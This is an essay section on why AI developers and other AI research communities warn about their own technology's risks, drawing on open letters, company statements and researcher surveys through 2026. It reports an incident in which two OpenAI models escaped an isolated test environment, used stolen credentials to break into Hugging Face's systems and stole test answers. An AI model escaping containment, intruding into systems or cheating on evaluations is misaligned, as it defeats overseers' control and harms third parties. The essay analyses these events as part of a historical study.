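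Fears seem to have spread from one field to another. Sundaram quotes a letter in which Bertrand Russell told Albert Einstein that bacteriological warfare might soon be as dangerous as the hydrogen bomb. The historian Luis Campos argues on a Distillations podcast that mid-century fears of atomic testing, pollution and germs from space combined to make the public wary of engineering biology. The committee on planetary contamination worried about nuclear explosions on the moon as well as microbes. Critics of gene drives have compared them to the atom bomb, and Jezebel's *This scientist is trying to stop a lab-created global disaster* draws a lesson for Esvelt's field from the secrecy of the Manhattan Project.

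It is harder to show that the memory of the bomb led anyone to speak. Lederberg mentioned Hiroshima only in passing in his interview, as a reason to tolerate the space race, because he thought it better for the superpowers to demonstrate their technology in space than on another city. The comparison of gene drives with the bomb came from ETC Group in 2016, two years after Esvelt's warning.

Network engineers and CFC makers also knew about Hiroshima. If another field's disaster counted, the table would show "yes" for every field except fission, and the column couldn't explain why only some fields warned. Hiroshima may have made all scientists somewhat readier to warn, but a comparison with a single earlier case can't establish that. Letters and diaries from before a warning would be better evidence of Hiroshima's influence than later interviews, because people who have already spoken out have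 a reason to mention the bomb.

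## Developers of the most capable AI models, 2015–2026

The companies that train the most capable AI models, or *frontier developers*, can serve as a tenth case. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have outside contact, a powerful technology and plenty of scrutiny. The rule that fitted the other nine fields predicts that they will warn about the risks of their work, and they do. But this is a weak test, because anyone who applies the rule in 2026 already knows the outcome.

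AI developers are harder to reconcile with the idea that scientists raise the risks of their own work when they have little to lose. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion when it first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Eleven days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, for the second time that autumn.

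### Principles, a delayed release and resignations

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Puerto Rico conference, held an invitation-only meeting at Asilomar that produced 23 principles for AI. One was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and another was that systems designed to improve themselves should be subject to strict controls. According to the guide *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, the principles' supporters included leaders of AI laboratories, as well as Yann LeCun, a prominent researcher who doubts that AI threatens human survival.

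Blue and Hogan's *Getting democracy wrong* (2024) argues that the organisers of the 2017 meeting copied the faults of the 1975 one. Invited experts set the agenda, the public had no part in it, and companies kept control of how to govern AI. Blue and Hogan recall that when many organisers of the original Asilomar conferences met again 25 years later, those present agreed their model was out of date, partly because commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves. AI companies had the same conflict of interest in 2017. Blue and Hogan also find many of the principles vague. The vagueness probably helped LeCun and people who feared extinction to support the same list, but it also made it hard to tell when a company had broken a principle.

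OpenAI went further in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a program that could continue almost any passage of text. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news, so it published only a small version at first. It released larger versions over the next nine months while it looked for misuse, and found no strong evidence of any. Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention. Amodei, then its vice president of research, had helped to develop GPT-2 (The Singju Post, 2025). OpenAI both warned of a risk and limited its own release, but it gave up little by waiting because it was still a non-profit with no product to sell.

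In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking for a six-month pause, but hardly any company leaders apart from Elon Musk supported it. In May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It described a graver danger than the letter had but didn't ask anyone to stop, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it.

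Geoffrey Hinton, who had led the Toronto group whose neural network won the image contest in 2012, also signed it. He left Google in May 2023, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company, though he added that Google had acted responsibly. He was 75 and famous, so he had much less to lose than a junior employee.

William Saunders spent three years at OpenAI working on alignment, which means getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend. When the company drafted a framework for rating its models' dangers, he noticed that it did not rule out releasing a model rated "Critical", a level that covered threats to humanity as a whole. A senior executive asked, in effect, whether he couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several colleagues argued that OpenAI should commit to not releasing such a model unless it could first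 reduce the risk, and the company did so. Their objection, like Pollack's telephone call in 1971, was private and led to restraint. Many or all of those who spoke up have since left OpenAI.

Saunders had planned to leave OpenAI quietly. Then he received an agreement under which departing employees could lose millions of dollars in shares if they said anything negative about the company. OpenAI backed away from these terms after they became public. In June 2024 thirteen people, most of them former OpenAI employees, published an open letter warning of AI's risks and asking for a "right to warn" about them. They wanted protection for people who raise concerns, but did not ask companies to restrain their AI work. The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* reports that the signatories accused AI companies of retaliating against people who raised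 concerns.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of several competing companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that its abilities might then grow faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" this development. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed.

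The signatories did not yet ask any company to slow down, and they disagreed about whether any company should. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that survival depended on coordinating to slow down. His colleague Dean Ball did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, admired the wording because he thought a blunter statement would have attracted fewer signatures. Nate Soares, of the research institute MIRI, thought it much too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, somebody would close it, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the bridge's benefits to commuters.

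OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording. The statement is therefore weaker evidence of independent dissent than its signatures suggest, but it is strong evidence that people at rival companies shared a concern.

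### What the companies gave up

On 12 September Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. A few days earlier Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, had left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development*, 2026).

Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would give outside evaluators employee-level access, companies in democracies would agree on limits, and governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which lets outsiders verify restraint but doesn't slow development.

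Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, came with further limits on Anthropic's own work. The company had postponed pretraining of its next models, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the programs that detect misuse. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on future models. Amodei wants a law imposing such waits on everyone, but he had recommended 60 to 90 days rather than 14 (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026).

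OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. In it, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman favoured continuing to build smarter AI but limiting how capable it becomes relative to people. They suggested measuring capability by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that companies could easily game this measure.

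Some employees were more alarmed than their employers. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed anyone could safely release the companies' strongest models. Some thought the companies should stop training new models, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model inside the company "doesn't make it safe", and that Anthropic might hold back even if that hurt the company.

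The table sorts these events by the three thresholds and treats a company as an organised group.

| Event | Warning | Restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI principles, January 2017 | Collective, but mild | Principles without penalties |
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Collective, by one company | Staged release over nine months |
| Hinton's departure, May 2023 | Individual | None |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Collective | None |
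| "Right to warn" letter, June 2024 | Collective | None |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Collective | None |
| Amodei's first essay, September 2026 | Individual, with his company's backing | Outside evaluators at Anthropic |
| Amodei's second essay, November 2026 | Individual, with his company's backing | Training delay, release pause and 14-day wait |
| OpenAI's proposal, November 2026 | Collective, by one company | Limits proposed for the industry |
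| Staff fears reported by Axios, November 2026 | Doubtful, because the speakers were anonymous | None |

Frontier developers repeatedly issued joint warnings but seldom accepted restraints that put them at much of a disadvantage. The fields that restrained themselves in the earlier comparison were young, and little business depended on their technology. That description fit OpenAI in 2019 but not Anthropic in 2026.

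### More powerful models and a break-in

The perceived power of AI models explains when developers showed restraint better than it explains when they first gave warnings. The people who drew up the 2017 principles were worried about machines that nobody could yet build. Amodei writes that a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones they had. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By the autumn of 2026, he thought AI was advancing drastically faster because it was helping to build its successors. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

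Amodei's explanation is convenient for a company that kept building AI models in 2023. But the staged release of GPT-2 also suggests that a model's perceived power matters, even when the perception is wrong. OpenAI held GPT-2 back because it seemed powerful at the time, though it looks weak now.

The other reason Amodei gives is an incident OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026. Two of its models, one of them unreleased, broke out of an isolated test environment and reached the Internet. They then used stolen credentials to get into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its test.

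Nobody was hurt in the incident, and Amodei describes the economic damage as minimal. But he thinks a more capable group of AI agents with the same aims could have been catastrophic, and that every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened to it. This makes the near miss a salient disaster for the field.

The warnings began before the incident, as Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June. The incident may have added signatures to the July statement, which appeared a week after the disclosure. Its effect on restraint is clearer. Altman said it forced OpenAI to pause its own training and was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". OpenAI also shut off researchers' access to the unreleased model. Like the worm of 1988, the break-in seems to have done more to get people to act than to inform them of the danger.

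It also tested the framework that Saunders had helped to change. Several outside experts told *Fortune* that the models may have reached the "Critical" level, at which OpenAI had promised to pause development until it had better controls. OpenAI has not confirmed whether they did.

### Congress, the states and the courts

Economists' model of restraint as insurance against legislation fits frontier developers poorly, at least for Congress. Developers who were restraining themselves to head off a law would be unlikely to ask for one, but Amodei did, and the Republican leadership of the House of Representatives turned him down. The day after his September essay, Speaker Mike Johnson said on television that making AI safe was the companies' responsibility (Kyle Saunders, *Mike Johnson Told the AI Companies to Regulate Themselves*, 2026).

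Other parts of government were a greater threat to the companies. In the two months before the July statement, the Trump administration had restricted several new models, with few published rules. Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. A company in this position might prefer a strict law to unpredictable orders. In September the legislators who sponsored three state laws on frontier AI called the recent incidents a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Companies may also have hoped for one federal law instead of many state ones, though this is speculation.

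On 12 November several non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to stop them from developing more advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs cited company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. The suit gave executives a reason to say less, but Amodei published another warning eighteen days later.

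### What employees can say safely

It became easier for employees to speak publicly between 2024 and 2026, at least when their employer agreed with them. In September Anthropic's alignment lead wrote under his own name that development was becoming too fast to keep safe, but he was quoting his chief executive's essay. The July signatories also had their companies' endorsement. In Granovetter's threshold model, the names of several founders would have made it easier for others to sign.

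Many signatories hid their names, even though their chief executives supported the statement or had signed it. In *Pacing the Frontier*, the user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list on the day the statement appeared and counted 1,134 signatories, of whom 267, nearly a quarter, were anonymous. Some may have wanted privacy, but others may have doubted that their executives' support would last.

The people who told Axios that their companies should stop training also stayed anonymous. Some employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profit first. Employees still seem to take a risk when they say their own company should stop, even though it seems to have become safe to call for a coordinated slowdown across the industry.

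Developers have also been penalised for restraint. After Anthropic refused to let the US military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk". TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then urged their employers to resist similar pressure. Both companies were reportedly negotiating at the time for the arrangement that Anthropic had rejected.

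### Founders who were already worried

Some frontier developers had founders who already believed AI was dangerous, whereas in most fields the builders have to be persuaded of the danger. DeepMind's founders signed the open letter of January 2015. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he began working on AI's risks in 2016, long before he helped to found Anthropic, and asked himself whether to work in the field at all. He decided that the size of the risk depended on the choices of those who built AI, so careful people could reduce it by taking part.

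Anthropic then attracted employees who thought the same way. According to a count by Andrew Trask, reproduced by thezvi, 9.8 per cent of its employees had signed the July statement by that evening, compared with 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind. The percentages are rough because Trask took employee numbers from LinkedIn and included people who don't do research. More leaders had also signed at Anthropic than at the other two companies, which may have encouraged their staff.

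This kind of selection would also explain why the same people warn about AI and build it. People who think the danger is a reason not to build AI are unlikely to join a frontier developer, and any who do join may later leave, as Coxon did. Those who stay tend to believe both that AI is dangerous and that their own company should be building it.

But prior concern about AI isn't enough to make a developer raise its risks. Musk warned about AI for years, signed the pause letter in March 2023 and founded the AI company xAI a few months later. In 2026 thezvi described xAI, by then part of SpaceX, as conspicuously missing from the July statement. Meta was not founded in response to AI risk, yet a substantial number of its employees signed the statement.

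### Marketing, regulation and the race

Critics have a simpler explanation for why these companies spoke about risks despite their financial interests. They say warnings are good for business, because a chief executive who says his product might overpower humanity is also telling investors how powerful it is. Quartz made a version of this objection to an essay Amodei published in January 2026, saying it also read "as a positioning statement". Amodei says that responsible practices have helped Anthropic to recruit, and sometimes to attract customers and press attention.

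This may explain some of what executives say, but it doesn't explain Amodei's work on risk before Anthropic existed, or employees' anonymous complaints. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face incident is less useful evidence, because Hugging Face had already told the police about the intrusion and OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet. The companies' share prices are also inconclusive. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day it announced its delay, but they had fallen below their initial price the week before, and many other things affect share prices.

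A second charge is regulatory capture, meaning that an industry gets the government to write rules that suit it. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, applied the term to Amodei's November plan. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has faced this accusation before. The charge is plausible for some parts of the plan, because a large company can easily pay for risk assessments and outside audits that a new competitor might not be able to afford.

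The charge fits the proposed waiting periods less well, because they would delay whichever company has the most advanced model. Amodei says that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months and nobody else waited, a 14-day wait would use up about 15 per cent of its lead, a six-week wait nearly half, and a 90-day wait almost all of it. In practice the waits would set Anthropic back less, because it could still use the new model for work other than improving future models. A law that applied to every company would help the leader by making its competitors wait too, but they would still have time to reach the leader's present level.

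The same arithmetic best explains why commercial stakes did not keep developers silent. Like one of the ten laboratories in the earlier example, a frontier developer may gain from a general slowdown and has no reason to avoid calling for one, but it has a strong reason not to slow down alone. This would explain why company leaders signed the extinction statement but not the pause letter in 2023, and why the July signatories asked the government for tools instead of asking their employers to stop.

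Sacks reasonably objected to this in September, telling Amodei that Anthropic was itself the frontier and should go ahead without pretending to need anyone's permission. Anthropic's delay in November partly answered him, since no law required it and no rival had promised to match it. The company was willing to give up six weeks, but Amodei still opposes a pause. He argues that a pause would be infeasible and would risk letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

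### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic sold its shares, the Center for AI Safety and a coalition of prominent people released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public, and lobbying for rules that served its own interests. They concluded that it was "not a safe AI company". The center's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), contrasts Anthropic's safety branding with what it calls a "reckless attempt" to build self-improving AI. More than 1,000 people signed the statement within a week.

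The organisers' best evidence was Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause, which they cited, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. A company that expected to stay ahead while keeping such a promise would have had little reason to drop it. We would expect this decision from the example of the ten laboratories, but it also means that Anthropic withdrew a restraint as its warnings became more urgent.

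The signatories disagreed about AI. Soares thinks it could wipe people out, while Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, is a leading advocate of developing it faster. Both could object to a company that builds a technology after warning that it is dangerous. Some signatories had competing interests, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, but others had no obvious ones, including Thomas Dietterich, a member of the AAAI panel of 2008–09.

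In his November essay, Amodei defends Anthropic's strategy. He writes that the "Race to the Top" means showing that responsible practices are possible so that competitors copy them, not rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. He concedes that leading the field gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds everyone up, and that the company has made many mistakes. He says it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

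Nobody can observe what OpenAI and Google would have done without Anthropic, so it is hard to say whether the industry would be more dangerous without it. It is easier to check whether Anthropic keeps its promises. The company dropped one commitment in February and could also drop its 14-day wait, which Amodei calls an experiment. It has since begun working with embedded evaluators, whom the chemical companies in Responsible Care did not have. These evaluators can report broken commitments, but reporting is a weaker sanction than the National Institutes of Health's power over grants.

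## Other AI research communities: vision, language, robotics and protein design

Frontier developers employ only a small share of AI researchers. Many others write programs that recognise faces, translate text, control robots or design proteins, and may never train a frontier model. These groups attend different conferences, and their work carries different risks. Treating them as one field hides which groups have warned about their own research.

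### What AI researchers worry about

Katja Grace, who wrote the 2015 case study of Asilomar, also leads a series of surveys for AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In October 2023 her team wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and offered to pay them to respond. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from 2,778 people, a response rate of 15 per cent. Each answered one of three versions of a question about the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 per cent for two versions and 10 per cent for the third.

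The third version asked only about extinction or disempowerment resulting from a loss of control over AI. This can't be more likely than extinction or disempowerment from AI for any reason, yet its median estimate was higher. The two groups were random samples, so respondents were evidently giving rough impressions. Still, depending on the version, 41 to 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more.

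The next summer, a team at University College London let respondents name the danger themselves. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 authors of AI preprints and analysed 4,260 completed surveys. Their reported response rate of 7.6 per cent counts everyone who started the survey, while the replies they analysed come to 4.3 per cent of the invitations. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3 per cent named a threat to humanity's existence, and another 4 per cent mentioned alignment or control. Malicious use, misuse and misinformation were each named by between 9 and 11 per cent.

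O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that the public debate exaggerates how much researchers care about existential risk. But an open question about a single worry will produce a low figure for almost any answer. About 9 per cent of respondents named misinformation, but Tech Brew (2025) reports that 77 per cent chose it when the same survey let people choose several harms from a list. A researcher could also put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry more about misinformation, which is already a problem.

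Two smaller surveys asked whether catastrophic risks deserve attention. In 2022, Michael and colleagues asked language researchers whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) asked a mixed group of AI experts whether technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

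| Survey | Replies, and share of those invited | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, 2022 | 327 (about 5%) | Whether an AI catastrophe as bad as nuclear war is plausible this century | 36% agreed |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | Chance of extinction or severe disempowerment | Median of 5% or 10% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 4,260 (4%) | Their one greatest worry | 3% named existential risk |
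| Field, published 2025 | 111 (10%) | Whether researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% agreed |

With such low response rates, people who care about the subject might be overrepresented. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good reason to think this did not produce the 5 per cent median. The invitation did not mention risk, and respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and promised to publish the results soon.

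These surveys are old for a field that changes this fast. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, 35 per cent of Grace's respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39 per cent said faster. Researchers may well have become more cautious as AI became more capable, but the two surveys asked different people different questions, which could also explain the difference.

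### Belief, employer and familiarity

O'Donovan and colleagues found that 51 per cent of respondents thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable and 24 per cent did not. Existential risk or alignment was the greatest worry for 5 per cent of the believers and 1 per cent of the sceptics. The sceptics were more likely to worry about hype (10 per cent, compared with 2 per cent of believers). This fits the idea that people warn about a technology when they think it is powerful. But the believers were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so believing that a technology is powerful can also make people impatient to have it.

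Employers seem to matter less than one might expect. In one survey, researchers in companies agreed more often than those in universities that the public worries too much about AI's risks, but were also more worried about hype and jobs. In Grace's survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was at least 5 per cent in both industry and universities. Neither survey separated out researchers at the few companies that train frontier models.

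Field compared safety researchers with other experts and found a much larger difference. Participants rated their agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5. Safety researchers averaged 1.6, academics 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship on AI safety, so their concern was to be expected.

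Many of the other experts were barely familiar with the arguments. Sixty-three per cent of the whole sample had at most heard the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Among people who knew about "scalable oversight", methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

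Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. The cases of nanotechnology and GM crops did not settle whether knowledge explains concern, and the evidence here is also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05). People who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety, which could explain some of the correlation.

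Field's survey included an experiment that could separate the two explanations. Each participant read one of four passages, chosen at random: one by Stuart Russell, one from Bill Joy's 2000 essay, a dramatic near-future scenario, or a news story that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. Knowledge may still matter, because a five-minute passage teaches much less than years of study, but simply telling researchers the arguments doesn't seem to change many minds.

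We can't learn much from these surveys about how vision researchers differ from, say, roboticists. O'Donovan and colleagues invited authors in both vision and language but did not compare them. Grace and colleagues found similar opinions at the conferences they had surveyed before and the ones they added in 2023, but all of these conferences cover AI in general. They also left out the main conferences on AI ethics, which Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face criticizes in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. That matters here because people who study a technology's effects have often been the first to raise its dangers. To compare the communities, we have to look at what each has done.

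### Computer vision

Vision researchers teach computers to interpret images, including images of people. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri and Agnew, 2023) examined more than 40,000 documents, covering three decades of vision papers and the patents that drew on them. In the annotated sample, the large majority of papers and patents described technology for extracting data about humans. The number of papers that fed into surveillance patents rose more than fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. Kalluri and Agnew also found that authors often used language that obscured the connection with surveillance.

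Part of the increase must come from the growth of the field, and a patent doesn't prove that anyone built the product. Kalluri and Agnew found that most papers with later patents contributed to surveillance, but this finding leaves out papers that led to no patents. Even so, vision researchers would find it hard to argue that surveillance is a rare misuse of their work.

Some computer vision researchers have raised concerns about their own field. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial programs for guessing a person's sex from a photograph were wrong for up to 35 per cent of darker-skinned women but less than 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men. In 2020 Joseph Redmon, who had created a popular program for detecting objects, said he had stopped doing vision research because of its military uses and the threat to privacy.

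In June 2020 a policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, a leading computing society, issued a collective warning, calling for a halt to uses of face recognition that could foreseeably violate people's rights. That month IBM left the face recognition business, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to American police for a time. By then researchers had contact with people outside the field, the technology worked, and it was under heavy scrutiny as protests against police violence spread across the United States. But the warning was not early, since Detroit police had already arrested an innocent man, Robert Williams, in January after a false match.

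Vision researchers found it easier to address deepfakes, realistic fake videos of real people, than surveillance. After deepfakes spread online in late 2017, many researchers began building programs to detect them. Scientists could acknowledge the danger and turn it into a research topic, as they could with the toxicity of nanoparticles. They cannot do the same with surveillance, because a better face-recognition program is usually better for surveillance too.

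### Language research

Language researchers began to discuss their field's effects before its programs were very capable. In 2016 Dirk Hovy, a language researcher, and Shannon Spruit, an ethicist, warned at the field's main conference that a program trained on one group's speech may serve other groups badly, and that a method for identifying the author of a historical text could also unmask an anonymous dissident. The contact with an ethicist fits the predictors. The technology's perceived power fits less well, because even a weak program could cause the harms they described if people relied on it, as with the unreliable military software of the 1980s.

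In 2020 Gebru and Mitchell, who by then led Google's ethical AI team, wrote the best-known warning, a paper with the linguist Emily Bender and others on the dangers of ever-larger language models. They were concerned about bias, energy use and the risk that readers would mistake fluent text for understanding. Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. She left in December in a dispute over this request. Google said she had resigned, while she said she had been fired. Google dismissed Mitchell two months later, saying that she had broken its code of conduct. Both were well known and soon found other work, but a junior colleague might have concluded from their departures, as from Ignacio Chapela's fight for tenure, that raising risks could endanger a career.

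The main language conferences responded around the same time by sending papers that raised ethical concerns to special reviewers, and some later required every paper to include a section on its limitations. These measures restrain individual papers but don't amount to a warning about the field as a whole. In 2022, the field's researchers were still divided over whether their work posed any catastrophic risk.

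### Robotics

Roboticists have mostly warned about weapons. Robotics and AI researchers signed the July 2015 letter against autonomous weapons, which argued that such weapons were feasible within years and might become as common as Kalashnikov rifles. The warning came early, under the conditions that predict such warnings. The technology seemed close, campaigners had been working on the subject, and governments had begun to discuss it at the United Nations the year before. The signatories also gave up little by signing, since few of them wanted to build weapons.

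In October 2022 six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics and the Chinese company Unitree, pledged not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots or help others do so. They were reacting to people who had mounted guns on commercial robots. They said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves.

The pledge has the weaknesses economists would expect. It has no penalties, and a manufacturer can't easily control what a buyer does with a robot. Ghost Robotics, which sells four-legged robots to armed forces and had displayed one with a rifle the year before, did not sign. The companies with the least military business had the least revenue to lose by signing.

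### Protein design

Protein designers use AI to invent proteins that don't exist in nature, which could become medicines or, if misused, toxins. One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees had been amazed by the field's lack of safety rules, but in March 2024 more than 90 scientists published a set of voluntary commitments. They promised, among other things, to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. A designed protein is only information until somebody makes it, and making it usually starts with ordering the DNA.

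The protein designers who signed accepted limits on their work before any known harm, and their field was small enough that its leaders had discussed the subject at a meeting in Seattle the previous autumn. Their warning was very mild, since they also said that the benefits of current tools far outweighed the potential for harm. Most signatories had to change little, because many large DNA suppliers already screened their orders. The signatories were also under scrutiny, as an American executive order of October 2023 had called for screening rules for federally funded research.

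The screening that the commitments relied on had a gap. In October 2025 researchers led by Microsoft, including Eric Horvitz, reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that screening programs missed some of them. The researchers made none of these proteins. Before publishing, they told the programs' developers and worked with them on improvements that caught most, but not all, of the redesigned sequences. They also restricted access to the most sensitive details.

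Computer security researchers often report a flaw to people who can fix it before telling the public. This addresses the worry that a warning about misuse will teach people how to misuse the technology. It works only when somebody can fix the problem first, so vision researchers could not take this approach to the risks of surveillance.

### When a conference requires authors to discuss risk

Few researchers volunteer warnings about their own work, so some conferences have tried requiring all authors to discuss possible harms. When NeurIPS introduced impact statements in 2020, it told authors it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement. Authors could also write that the requirement did not apply to their work.

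A rule like this should help people who are worried but reluctant to speak first. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer cut a sentence about hazards from their 1973 paper. Under the NeurIPS rule, that sentence would not have stood out, because every paper had to have a statement. The rule also encourages people with nothing to say to write something empty, as Internet engineers did in their required security sections.

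Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all the papers NeurIPS accepted that year. In 2022 they concluded that authors had needed better incentives, clearer guidance and more open discussion of what makes a good statement. By then the conference had replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist on which authors say whether they have discussed possible harms. We can't tell from the statements whether the rule made anyone think differently, because there was no comparable group of authors who didn't have to write one.

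Asking researchers about risks before they start a project, and making funding depend on the answer, may work better than asking when they submit a paper and the work is finished. At Stanford, Michael Bernstein and colleagues made an ethics review a condition of receiving certain AI research grants. Applicants described the risks of their projects to society, and a panel could ask for changes before the university released the money. In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, and 58 per cent of the researchers who answered a survey said the process had influenced their project's design. People may exaggerate the influence of a process their own university runs, but adding a paragraph to a finished paper would probably influence far fewer projects.

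Neither kind of requirement is likely to produce a collective warning by itself. Nearly a quarter of the answers to O'Donovan and colleagues' open question concerned how people use AI, such as misuse or overuse. An author can likewise fill an impact statement with what other people might do. But two-thirds of the same respondents agreed that the creators of AI systems should be held responsible for those systems' effects.

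### The community least likely to warn early

The table applies the rule that fitted the nine earlier fields. The rule predicts a warning when a field has outside contact and either perceived power or outside scrutiny. The codes are rough judgements, like the earlier ones.

| Community and danger | Outside contact | Perceived power | Outside scrutiny | What the community did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
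| Vision: surveillance, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Warned after harm; some companies limited sales |
| Language: bias and misuse, 2016–2021 | Yes | Mixed | Mixed | Individual warnings; ethics review |
| Robotics: weapons, 2015 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Early warning; pledge by six companies in 2022 |
| Protein design: misuse, 2024 | Yes | Mixed | Yes | Mild early warning and restraint |
| Robotics: general-purpose robots in homes and workplaces, 2026 | Mixed | No | Mixed | No prominent collective warning |

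The rule fits the communities that warned, but all of those outcomes were known in advance. The case of computer vision also shows that the rule can predict whether a community will warn without predicting whether the warning will come in time.

The last row is a real prediction. Based on the predictors, robotics is the least likely of these communities to warn early about its own work, apart from weapons. Most roboticists have often seen their machines fall over or drop things, so they have little reason to think of them as powerful. Workplace safety specialists study robot injuries, but mainly as a matter of engineering standards. Companies hoping to sell robots to households also have much to lose by calling them dangerous.

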